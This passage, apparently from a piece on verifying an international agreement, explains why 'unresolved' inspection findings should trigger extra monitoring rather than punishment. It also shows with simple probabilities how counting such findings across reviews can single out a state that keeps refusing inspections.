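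Finally, the council could record an allegation as "unresolved", as in the last ending of the worked dispute, and state what evidence would settle it. But a guilty state would welcome that finding. If refusing an inspection always led to an unresolved finding and nothing else, State B could cheat and refuse every time.

An unresolved finding should therefore bring extra monitoring of the site for a fixed period, but no punishment. The parties should also count these findings. If an honest state has a 5% chance of an unresolved finding at each review, it has a 36% chance of having none in 20 reviews and a 1.6% chance of having four or more. Four findings would justify a much closer look, unless one unusual but legal data centre had caused them all.
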